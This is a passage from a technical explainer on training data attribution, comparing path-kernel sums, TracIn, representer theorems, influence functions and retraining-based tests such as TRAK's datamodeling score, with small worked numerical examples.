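|---|---|---|
| Path sum, small start | about 0.25 | about 0.75 |
| Path sum, large start (u = 10, v = (0, 0)) | about 0 | about 1 |
| Last-layer sum, either start | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last-layer shares come from refitting u with a tiny penalty. Both examples have the same feature and the same remaining error, so they get the same weight.

With the small initialization, v₁ and v₂ are almost equal by the time the outputs rise noticeably. If v is their common value, u² is about 2v². The tangent kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is then v², and the kernel of (0, 1) with itself is v² + u² = 3v². The two errors are also nearly equal, so the shares are in a ratio of about 1 to 3.

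Two of these four parts come from the kernel's last-layer term, one for each example. The other two come from the feature extractor's term, u² x·x', which is zero between the two inputs, so both belong to (0, 1). Half of the output came from changing u, to which both examples contributed equally, and half came from raising v₂, to which only (0, 1) could contribute. The last-layer sum divides the whole output as if it had all come from changing u. From the large start, u hardly moved, and raising v₂ produced nearly all of the output.

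Both runs end with the same function, so nobody could work out the path shares from that function alone. This is a drawback for a user who has only the final network, but it is unavoidable if the shares are to describe how the network learned.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived this sum and drew a much stronger conclusion from it. A kernel machine is a model of the form Σᵢ aᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, possibly followed by a fixed nonlinear function. To reach this form, Domingos defined the path kernel as the tangent kernel integrated over training, then multiplied and divided each share by it:

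aᵢ = −∫ L'ᵢ(t) Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt / ∫ Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt

Each example's weight is the negative of its loss derivative, averaged over training, with the moments when the example most resembled the test input x counting most. But this average depends on x, so the weight is different for every prediction.

Suppose an example's error is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second, with each half lasting one unit of time. Its tangent kernel is 4 and then 1 with test input A, and 1 and then 4 with test input B. The path kernel is 5 in both cases, but the example's share is 4.2 for A and 1.8 for B. Its weight must therefore be 0.84 for A and 0.36 for B, so no single weight gives both shares.

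Domingos acknowledges that both aᵢ and b depend on x, unlike in ordinary kernel machines, and argues that the aᵢ still play a similar role. The difference matters more than this suggests, because if weights may depend on the test input, any function can be written in this form with a single example, by setting that example's weight to the function's value divided by the kernel (wherever the kernel isn't zero). The form therefore doesn't restrict what a network can compute. The information is in the integrals, which the division doesn't change. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) treats as an open question whether such models form a wider class than kernel machines.

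The division can also fail, because the path kernel may be zero when the share is not if the tangent kernel changes sign during training. Even when the division works, the size of the weight means little. After the two-input network has fitted both labels, its tangent kernel stays constant and positive, so further training increases the path kernel and lowers the weights without changing the function.

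The other leftover term is b, the initial output f₀(x). This term is unimportant if the network's output before training is small. In fine-tuning, f₀ is the pretrained network, so the path sum divides among the training examples only the change that fine-tuning made to the output.

Domingos also proposed leaving the loss derivative inside the integral, which gives every example the weight −1. The similarity of example 1 to example 2 then contains the loss derivative of example 1 but not of example 2, so it is generally not symmetric and therefore not a kernel. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* to a later version by Chen and colleagues, who put the derivative's absolute value inside the integral.

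Domingos has good reason to describe a network's weights as "effectively a superposition of the training examples". Under gradient flow, the final parameters equal the initial ones plus a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples, added up over time. He also argues that deep learning does not really discover new representations, because it relies on the gradients of a predefined function. The architecture is fixed in advance, but the gradients also depend on the parameters, which change during training. Fort and colleagues benefited from training their network for a few passes before linearising it, which would not have helped if the gradients were fixed features.

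### Exact sums for finite steps

Actual training takes finite steps, so gradient flow is only an approximation. Domingos considered it a good one in practice because learning rates have to be small to avoid divergence. Bell and colleagues showed how to do without the approximation.

They connect the parameters before a step, θₛ, to those after it, θₛ₊₁, by a straight line. The change in the output at x equals the average gradient at x along this line times the movement of the parameters. That movement is −ε Σᵢ L'ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ε is the learning rate and everything is evaluated at θₛ. In one step, example i therefore contributes

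−ε L'ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)·ḡ(x)

where ḡ(x) is the average gradient at the test input. Adding this up over all examples and steps, plus the initial output, gives the final output exactly.

Suppose the network f(x) = abx starts at a = b = 1 and takes one gradient step on the example x = 1 with label 3, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. The error is 2 and the gradient of the output is (1, 1), so the step moves both parameters to 2. The output at x = 1 rises from 1 to 4, overshooting the label. Using the gradient from before the step gives the example a share of 2, which accounts for an output of only 3. Using the average gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters, (1.5, 1.5), gives a share of 3, which equals the actual change in output.

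Bell and colleagues tested the formula on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. When they used a single gradient per step, as earlier path kernels did, the sum did not match the network's predictions well, which shows that ordinary training steps can be too large for the gradient-flow formula. Averaging over 200 points on each line gave a close match. The theorem guarantees equality, so this match is mainly a check on the computation.

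The formula treats training and test inputs differently because it averages the gradient at the test input x but not at the training input xᵢ. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by tagging each input as training or test and letting the feature map depend on the tag. In the example above, the input x = 1 has the gradient (1, 1) as a training input and (1.5, 1.5) as a test input. The tags make each step's similarity a valid kernel, though not necessarily a continuous one.

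So far, the result is one kernel machine per step. Bell and colleagues combine these into a single kernel machine under two conditions. The initial output must be the same for every input, which they arrange by setting the last layer to zero before training, and the loss derivative must stay constant throughout training. Cross-entropy meets the second condition if the softmax and the logarithm are counted as part of the network, although losses normally become flatter as the network improves. The output is then a list of log-probabilities, and the loss is minus the entry for the correct label, so its derivative is always −1 in that entry and 0 in the others.

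This is a genuine kernel machine, with weights that don't depend on the test input. However, the change of output moves the error into the kernel. With two classes, the gradient of the correct label's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of the difference between the two logits, where p is the probability of the correct label. An example with p = 0.99 therefore has a gradient 0.01 times that of the logit difference. The kernel is small whenever the network already fits an example, so examples don't all matter equally even though their weights are equal. Whether other losses, such as squared error, also allow a single kernel is an open problem. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) avoids the extra conditions by keeping a separate kernel for each step.

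Even an exact sum requires choosing a path between the parameters at one step and the next. Bell and colleagues point out that the straight line is not the only valid path, and that changing the parameters one at a time gives the same total. But it may divide that total differently among the examples. Suppose a network's output at some input is ab, and in one step one example raises a from 1 to 2 while another raises b from 1 to 2. The output increases by 3. Along the straight line, each example gets 1.5. If a changes first, its example gets 1 and the other gets 2. The straight line has the advantage of treating the two examples alike. The choice hardly matters when steps are small. If both parameters rise only to 1.01, each example gets 0.01005 along the straight line, while changing a first gives 0.01 to its example and 0.0101 to the other.

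### TracIn

Computing the full path sum requires the gradient of every training example at every step. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, replaces the full path with a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. It also explains the loss on a test example instead of the network's output.

Its idealised version assumes that each step uses a single training example. The fall in the test loss during that step belongs to that example, and the sum over all examples is exactly the total fall in the test loss. This fails for batches, since there is no obvious way to divide the change among a batch's members. The paper therefore approximates the change by gradients, which add up over the batch. With checkpoints θ₁, …, θₘ and learning rates η₁, …, ηₘ, example i's score is

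Σₖ ηₖ ∇Lᵢ(θₖ)·∇L(θₖ)

where L is the loss on the test example. For a network with one output, each term equals ηₖ times the loss derivatives of both examples times the tangent kernel at that checkpoint. Apart from the test example's loss derivative, this is a coarse version of the path sum.

The formula makes two approximations. First, it uses gradients from before each step. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the estimated and actual changes in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. Second, it uses one checkpoint to represent a whole stretch of training, which assumes that between checkpoints the network visits each example once and the learning rate is constant. The error from this second approximation depends heavily on which checkpoints one saves. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full trace than those from the final checkpoint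 did.

The two-input network suggests why. At the small start, the kernel values of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the test input (0, 1) are in the ratio −1 to 3, so a checkpoint there would mark (1, 0) as working against the prediction. Halfway through the rise of the outputs, the ratio is about 1 to 3, which matches the path shares. At the end, both errors are zero, and so are all the scores. The paper therefore recommends checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. However, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

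Using checkpoints from earlier in training can help even when a method uses only the last layer. In one test, the TracIn paper changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 to wrong ones and trained a ResNet-56, which still learned to fit 99.6 percent of the training labels. Training examples were then ranked by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for representer point selection and influence functions. All three methods used only the last layer. A likely reason for the gap is that a network has little error left on a wrong label once it has memorised it, while earlier checkpoints still show a large error. The checkpoint after 30 passes through the training data also found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one after 150 passes found more mislabelled trucks.

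For some purposes, a few checkpoints may even be better than the exact trace. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that idealised TracIn almost certainly gives two identical examples different scores, because the network trains on them at different times. Checkpoint scores ignore the order, so identical examples get the same score. The exact trace is right for investigating one particular run, but someone deciding what data to collect would want scores that don't depend on the random order of the batches.

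### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Most networks are not trained with plain gradient descent. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sum to gradient descent with momentum and to AdamW.

With momentum, each gradient moves the parameters more than once. If the momentum parameter is 0.9, an example's gradient moves them again in the next step by 0.9 times as much, then by 0.81 times as much, and so on. At a constant learning rate, these movements add up to ten times the first one. The exact sum therefore has to include the example's contribution to later steps, even if their batches don't contain it. Counting only the step whose batch contains the example would capture about a tenth of its effect. This may not change how the examples rank, because the missing factor is roughly the same for all of them unless the test gradient changes much over those steps.

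Adaptive optimisers are more likely to change the ranking. Adam and AdamW divide the movement of each parameter by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Suppose a network has two parameters with divisors of 10 and 0.1, and the test gradient is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (10, 0) and another has (0, 0.1). Their inner products with the test gradient are 10 and 0.1, so ordinary gradient similarity scores the first example a hundred times higher. After Adam's divisors are applied, both contribute 1. The TracIn paper says its derivation should change with the optimiser but expects the checkpoint formula to remain the same. For Adam, that formula omits the divisors, which can matter a great deal.

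Eichin and colleagues include the divisors, which makes their sum exact, but they do not trace the divisors back to training examples. An example with very large gradients in one parameter raises that parameter's divisor, which reduces how far all other examples can move it. In the sum, this appears only as smaller shares for the other examples. The total is still correct, but part of that example's effect has no term of its own, much as in a last-layer sum.

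Weight decay adds a term that belongs to no example, because it shrinks the parameters regardless of the data. Representer point selection needs the penalty to get its sum over examples, but here the penalty's term is separate from the examples' shares and can become very large. At a stationary point with a penalty, the examples still push the parameters away from zero at every step and the decay pushes them back by the same amount, so the shares keep growing even though the function stays the same.

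In the three-example model from the last-layer derivation, the contributions at the test point (1, 0.5) were 0.25, 0.75 and −0.375. If gradient flow on the same penalised objective continues for another 30 units of time, the path shares change by 2.5, 7.5 and −3.75, and the decay term falls by 6.25. The changes in the path shares are exactly ten times the representer contributions. With fixed features, path shares therefore approach the proportions of the representer sum as training continues, but their size depends on when training stops. For a linear last layer, shrinking all past contributions along with the weights solves this problem, and the sum then converges to the representer sum.

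Eichin and colleagues found that both the training examples and the weight decay had large influences in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 with strong decay. The two total influences grew together, peaked near step 1,700 and then declined, with the decay dominating at the end. After the network had memorised the training data, a cyclic pattern emerged in which the influence of one sum on another depended on the difference between their results. A single similarity averaged over the whole run would have blurred this change.

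Their formula reproduced every class decision of three small networks when they averaged each test gradient over 100 points per step. With 10 points, it matched the transformer's decisions 74.8 percent of the time. Computing the sums took about 20 hours on an H200 processor, while training and retraining the models took under 5 hours on part of a slower A100.

Dropping steps saves time but makes the sum inexact. On MNIST, Eichin and colleagues could leave out the 40 percent of steps that changed the loss least and still recover the predictions well. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, they had 37 checkpoints, so they simulated one training step from each. Their sum reproduced the simulated loss changes with an average error of less than 0.01 percent, which confirms the formula for those 37 steps but does not account for the training between checkpoints. Saved checkpoints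 also store momentum as a single average over past batches, which cannot be divided among the individual examples afterwards.

### Representer theorems with learnable features

The path sum accounts for changing features by tracking them through training. Several representer theorems instead describe the best possible network when the optimisation includes the features. These theorems are also exact, but their terms do not always correspond to training examples.

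Bohn, Griebel and Rieger (2017), in *A representer theorem for deep kernel learning*, consider a chain of functions in which each layer has its own fixed kernel and its own penalty. With two layers, the best network has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ K₁(g(xⱼ), g(x)), where g(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K₂(xᵢ, x)

Here g is the learned feature extractor, and each coefficient cᵢ is a vector if g has several outputs. The proof applies the classical argument at every layer.

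Each training example now has its own term in the outer sum and also helps to form g, which enters every term. αⱼK₁(g(xⱼ), g(x)) therefore leaves out part of example j's contribution and includes effects of all the other examples. *Analysis of Structured Deep Kernel Networks* (2021) likewise notes that minimisation determines the deep kernel itself. The result also covers only global minimisers, and Bohn and colleagues point out that finding the inner coefficients is usually a non-convex problem that can have many local minima.

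The theorem covers the two-input network if u and v each have a small squared penalty and the kernel in each layer is an ordinary inner product. The outer sum splits the output at (0, 1) equally between the two examples. The inner sum assigns all of the feature of (0, 1), which is v₂, to the example (0, 1). The theorem gives no rule for combining these two splits. The path shares from the small start, 0.25 and 0.75, are their average, because half of the output came from each layer. The path shares from the large start nearly match the inner split.

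In other theorems, the sums do not run over examples at all. Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, lets training choose the activation function of each unit, which is usually fixed as a ReLU. He penalises the total amount by which the slope of this function changes. The best activation functions can then take the form

σ(z) = b₁ + b₂z + Σₖ aₖ ReLU(z − τₖ)

This is a chain of straight segments. The sum runs over the knots τₖ, where the slope changes, and training determines their number and positions.

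The knots need not lie at training points. Suppose a function of one variable must pass through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Connecting the points gives ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 2), with knots at two of the training inputs. The function 2 ReLU(z − 1.5) fits the same points with a single knot, which is not at a training input. The slope changes by 2 in total in both cases, so the penalty is the same. Unser shows that, for more than two data points, some optimal function has at least two fewer knots than there are data points. But the knot at 1.5 does not correspond to any one example. It is where the line through the first two points meets the line through the last two, so moving any of the four could move it.

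The terms no longer correspond to training examples because the penalty is different. The classical proof relies on right angles, which are defined by a Hilbert space's inner product. Unser's penalty belongs to a Banach space, which has lengths but not necessarily angles. Parhi and Nowak's *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2020) treats networks with one hidden layer in a similar way, with a sum over hidden units that each respond to one direction in the input space. Their *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (2021) extends the approach to deep ReLU networks.

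These theorems help explain why trained networks take the form they do, but dividing an output among hidden units is different from dividing it among examples. After training from the small start, the two-input network has a single hidden unit with a weight of 0.84 on each coordinate. Each example raised one of these weights, so the only term in a sum over hidden units contains the effects of both examples.

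## Does an example's share predict the effect of removing it?

An example's share in a last-layer sum or a path sum can differ from the effect of removing it. Both sums divide up the output of one trained network, while a removal effect compares that network with one retrained without the example. If a developer deletes a suspicious photograph with a large share and retrains, the output may change by more or less than that share, even if the features stay fixed. The difference can be larger if the features change.

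### Removal with fixed features

In the three-example model, the score at the test point (1, 0.5) is 0.625. To find a removal effect, delete one example, keep 2λn at 1, and solve for W = (a, b) again. Without the example at (1, 0), the equations are

a = 1 − a − b

b = (1 − a − b) + (−1 − b)

and the solution is W = (0.6, −0.2), which gives a score of 0.5.

| Example removed | Its contribution | W after retraining | Score after retraining | Drop in score |
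|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (0, 1) | −0.375 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.7 | −0.075 |

The drops are smaller than the contributions because the remaining examples' weights change. Deleting (1, 0) removes its contribution of 0.25. The weight of (1, 1) then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds 0.15, and the weight of (0, 1) falls from −0.75 to −0.8, which subtracts 0.025.

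The drops are 50, 50 and 20 percent of the contributions, so no fixed factor converts one column into the other. A contribution and its drop can even have opposite signs. At the test point (0.2, 1), the example at (1, 0) contributes 0.05, yet removing it raises the score from −0.10 to −0.08. At the test point (0, 1), the same example contributes nothing, yet removing it raises the score from −0.25 to −0.20.

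The contributions do predict the effect of removing all the examples at once. Without data, the penalty shrinks W to zero, and the score falls by 0.625, the sum of the contributions. The drops from removing each of the three examples alone add up to only 0.425.

The effect of removing an example also depends on whether the developer holds λ or 2λn constant. With three examples, 2λn = 1 means λ = 1/6. If λ stays at 1/6 after (1, 0) is deleted, 2λn falls to 2/3, and retraining gives W = (0.77, −0.29) and a score of 0.629. The score now rises slightly, because the penalty is weaker relative to the summed loss, which more than makes up for the missing example.

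### When the features change too

Let W and φ describe the original network and W' and φ' the network retrained without an example. With ΔW = W' − W and Δφ(x) = φ'(x) − φ(x), the change in the output is

f'(x) − f(x) = ΔW φ(x) + W Δφ(x) + ΔW Δφ(x)

These terms are a last-layer part, a feature part and their product. Refitting only the last layer sets Δφ to zero, so it leaves out the feature part and the product.

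In the two-input network f(x) = u(v·x), removing (0, 1) changes the output at that input only by changing the learned features. Training on both examples from the small start ends with u = 1.19 and a feature of 0.84 for each input. If these features are frozen and u is refit to (1, 0) alone, the output at (0, 1) is still 1. If all parameters are instead retrained from the small start, v₂ stays at −0.01, because only the removed example has a gradient in v₂. Training ends with u = 1 and v₁ = 1, so the output at (0, 1) is −0.01.

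The last-layer part of this change is −0.19 × 0.84 = −0.16, the feature part is 1.19 × (−0.85) = −1.01, and the product of the two changes is −0.19 × (−0.85) = 0.16. From the large start, the feature part is −1 and the other two terms are almost zero.

The table compares the different measures at the test input (0, 1), rounded. The refit uses no penalty.

| | Small start: (1, 0) | Small start: (0, 1) | Large start: (1, 0) | Large start: (0, 1) |
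|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Path share | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removal, last layer refitted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after removal, all layers retrained | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The path shares are closer to the effects of full retraining than the last-layer shares are, but they don't measure removal effects. From the small start, (1, 0) gets a share of 0.25 because it helped to raise u. Without it, (0, 1) would have raised u alone, more slowly, and the output would still have reached 1. From the large start, the path shares match the removal effects because the tangent kernel between the two inputs is almost zero, so each example trains its own output. Lazy training alone doesn't guarantee this match, because two identical examples would each receive half the output even though removing either one would change nothing.

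The three-part split is harder to use on a large network, where retraining may arrange the same features differently. If a feature and its weight both change sign, the output stays the same, but a term that was 1 gets a last-layer part of −2, a feature part of −2 and a product of 4. Comparing a last-layer refit with full retraining avoids this problem. When Feldman and Zhang made that comparison on CIFAR-100, the refits showed almost none of the memorisation that full retraining revealed.

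### Influence functions against retraining

Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of removing an example, but they fail in the two-input network. Once the network fits both labels, the loss gradient at (0, 1) is zero, so the estimated effect of removing that example is also zero. Continuing to train without (0, 1) changes nothing either, because the network already fits (1, 0) exactly, so v₂ keeps the value it got from training on the deleted example.

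Retraining from the finished network like this is called a warm start. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used it as their ground truth. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the largest influence estimates, deleted each in turn, and continued training for 6 percent of the original number of steps. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay.

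| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The estimates mostly get worse with depth, and they also depend on the test image. For an image with a median loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. In a tiny network trained on flower measurements, where Basu and colleagues could compute the matrix of second derivatives exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But weight decay didn't always help. ResNet18 reached a correlation of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without it.

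Basu and colleagues defend the warm start by noting that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations in a check they ran. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found larger differences. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared influence estimates with warm-start retraining, retraining from scratch, and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The table gives rank correlations for the test loss on MNIST.

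| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.2 in either direction could easily arise by chance, so the first column is consistent with no relationship. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be explained by chance.

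The PBRF comes from a different training problem. Let θₛ be the finished network's parameters. To simulate the removal of example i, one minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(f_θ(xⱼ), f_θₛ(xⱼ)) − (1/n) Lᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which example j's loss at the new output exceeds a linear estimate from the old output. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two outputs agree. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing this term is equivalent to training on the old network's outputs instead of the labels, which is also how Yeh and colleagues refit a last layer. The second term raises the loss on example i, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. The PBRF describes how a trained network could get worse at one example while changing as little else as possible.

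Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. The three largest come from starting at the finished parameters, from the damping that keeps the parameters close to those values, and from stopping training before it fully converged. The errors from the linear approximation and the approximate matrix inverse were usually at least ten times smaller, so better algorithms for the inverse would do little to close the gap.

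They conclude that influence functions are not fragile but accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, which is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. That may be so, but the developer wants to know the effect of removing an example from training, and the PBRF does not measure that. In the two-input network, the output for the input (0, 1) stays at 1 under the PBRF, while a network trained without the example would output about 0. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also evaluates estimates for whole groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining, so agreement there does not establish what deleting a group from the training set would do.

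### How much of the mismatch is noise?

Retraining is also an unreliable way to measure the effect of removing a single example. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence estimates and the results of warm-start retraining. When they then trained the same network for two more passes on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of one training image.

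Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise on datasets small enough to check every pair of training and test images. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 MNIST images or 500 CIFAR-10 images, ten times with and ten times without each training image, and used the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested, for each pair, whether the average change in loss differed from zero. If removal never had an effect, the p-values of a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5. When the starting parameters varied randomly between runs, the p-values averaged 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When all runs shared starting parameters and only the batches differed, the averages were 0.03 and 0.49.

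On CIFAR-10, most removal effects were indistinguishable from noise, even after ten training runs with the example and ten without it. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a consistent effect, and they recommend using attribution scores only for those. But identifying those pairs requires the retraining that the scores were supposed to replace.

More training runs reduce the noise, but slowly. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reduces the noise by pairing runs. In its check on a small GPT-2 model, the full-data run and the runs that each omit one text share the same initial parameters and batch order. Testing 50 deletions with 50 random seeds still took 2,550 training runs, on a training set of only 1,024 text sequences.

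In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how removing an example changes the distribution of networks that random training can produce. Removal may change the distribution's mean, its spread, or both. In a small regression problem, removing one point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick images whose removal would reduce this variation, and retraining confirmed the choice. An example's share of a single network's output cannot contain this information, because the variation exists only across networks.

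*f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK are inconsistent when the training data are shuffled. It redefines an example's influence as how easily one can tell apart the distributions produced by training with and without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that single-example removal is "not broken, just noisy", and that the low correlations found earlier need not mean that influence functions fail. Noise probably explains much of the ImageNet result, but it can't be the whole explanation. The two-input network involves no randomness, because its initialization is fixed and gradient flow has no batches, yet the influence estimate is 0 and the removal effect is about 1.

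### Removing half the data

Larger deletions have larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from noise. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) use this in *TRAK* to test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They draw 100 random subsets, each with half the training data, train five networks on each subset, and average the five outputs for a test example. An attribution method predicts each averaged output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The method's linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averaged outputs, averaged over 2,000 test examples.

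A small version of this test deletes one example at a time from the three-example model and retrains it. At the test point (0.2, 1), the contributions of the remaining examples add up to −0.15, −0.70 and 0.65, and the retrained scores are −0.08, −0.40 and 0.32. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the representer sum gives the wrong sign for the effect of removing (1, 0). A method can therefore get a high datamodeling score by ranking datasets correctly, even if its individual numbers are wrong.

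In the two-input network, by contrast, the last-layer shares don't even rank the two examples correctly. They predict an output of 0.5 at (0, 1) after training on either example alone, but the actual outputs are 0 and 1. The path shares rank the examples correctly.

TRAK scored 0.355 on CIFAR-10 when it combined 100 trained networks. It depends on features that training has already shaped. A version with smaller random projections scored 0.100 using networks trained for one pass through the data and 0.308 using networks trained for 25 passes. Datamodels, which fit their scores directly to the outputs of retrained networks, also perform well on this test but can need tens of thousands of training runs. Park and colleagues used datamodel scores as a second reference, and on CIFAR-10 the rank correlation with them was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

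The similarity of last-layer features also did poorly. Park and colleagues conclude that it finds qualitatively compelling examples but does not meaningfully predict what happens when the data change. Similarity alone cannot distinguish examples that help a prediction from those that harm it. Representer point selection makes this distinction with its example weights, but Park and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so their result does not show how well its sums would predict such changes. Removal tests by Tsai and colleagues suggest that its rankings contain some information about the effect of removing examples, though usually less than rankings based on the tangent kernel.

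Scores on this test also look worse than they should. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that, for ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + r/R)

where R is the number of networks trained per subset and r is the variance from retraining divided by the variance between subsets. They estimate r at 3.43 for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. On CIFAR-10, then, the random seed matters more than which half of the data the network sees. With the usual five networks per subset, the measured correlation there is 77 percent of the true one. If rank correlations shrink in the same proportion, TRAK's 0.355 would correspond to about 0.46.

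Using more subsets doesn't remove this bias, but Vary and colleagues correct it by training at least two networks per subset to estimate the noise, then subtracting it. Their method reproduces a standard five-network score with a fifth to a half of the training runs. The correction matters most for comparing scores across tasks, because a low score on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect noisy training.

### Following a deletion through training

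A path sum records the direct effect of each example's gradient on the output. Deleting the example would also change the later gradients of all the others, and unrolled differentiation includes this. Suppose one reduces example i's weight in the loss by a small amount ε, and let rₜ be the resulting rate of change of the parameters at step t. For gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B examples,

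rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/B) ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)

where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's average loss. The last term appears only when the batch contains example i. The factor in front of rₜ carries earlier changes forward, and it usually shrinks them as the remaining examples compensate.

Two identical examples show what unrolling adds. Suppose both have feature 1 and label 1, the model's single weight starts at 0, and each step adds a quarter of each example's error to that weight. After ten steps the output is 0.999, and each example has a path share of 0.50. Unrolling estimates that removing one example would lower the output by 0.005, but the actual drop is 0.055. The estimate is too small because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's weight, but it reflects that the second copy can replace the first.

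Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. To avoid this, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into a few segments and treat the gradients and second derivatives as statistically constant within each. Their method, SOURCE, needed only six checkpoints in experiments with models of up to 120 million parameters. As far as they knew, no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

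When Bae and colleagues computed attribution scores from a single trained network, SOURCE had the highest datamodeling scores on all their tasks. Its advantage was clearest where influence functions lack justification. In one test, they corrupted part of the training data and stopped training after three passes, before the networks had converged. Influence functions then did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on converged networks. In another test, Bae and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and then a second, and examined how the first had affected the final predictions. SOURCE can track an example's effect from the first stage into the second, while influence functions treat both stages as a single dataset.

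All methods, including SOURCE, did much worse when the subsets left out only one training example. Bae and colleagues connect this with earlier doubts about using single-example retraining as a reference, such as those Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues raised in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

*MAGIC* (2025) avoids the noise by fixing all the randomness and predicting how one specific network would have turned out with different data. This matches a representer-style explanation better than the datamodeling score does, because the explanation also concerns a specific network. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* reports that averaging over several trained networks, as TRAK does, improves predictions markedly. However, the average describes the training procedure, not the network that someone wants explained.

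*MAGIC* uses metagradients, which are exact derivatives of the final output with respect to the weight of each training example. The REPLAY algorithm computes them using an amount of compute comparable to that of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions of the effects of removing data as near-perfect. If that holds widely, noise and crude approximations caused much of the earlier failure.

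Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of small changes in weight. In the two-input network, gradient flow would still bring the output on (0, 1) to 1 if that example had half or a tenth of its weight. Only a weight of exactly zero leaves v₂ untrained. The derivative at full weight is therefore zero, and extrapolating from it cannot predict that removing the example lowers the output by 1. A penalty on the parameters or early stopping would make the output vary with the weight.

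Longer training doesn't help either. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if the step size decays suitably and training converges to a local minimum, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a regression on concrete strength, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90 percent late in training. This gives influence functions a justification that doesn't require a convex loss, but it also means that both methods can fail to predict the same removal effects.

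### Same-class tests

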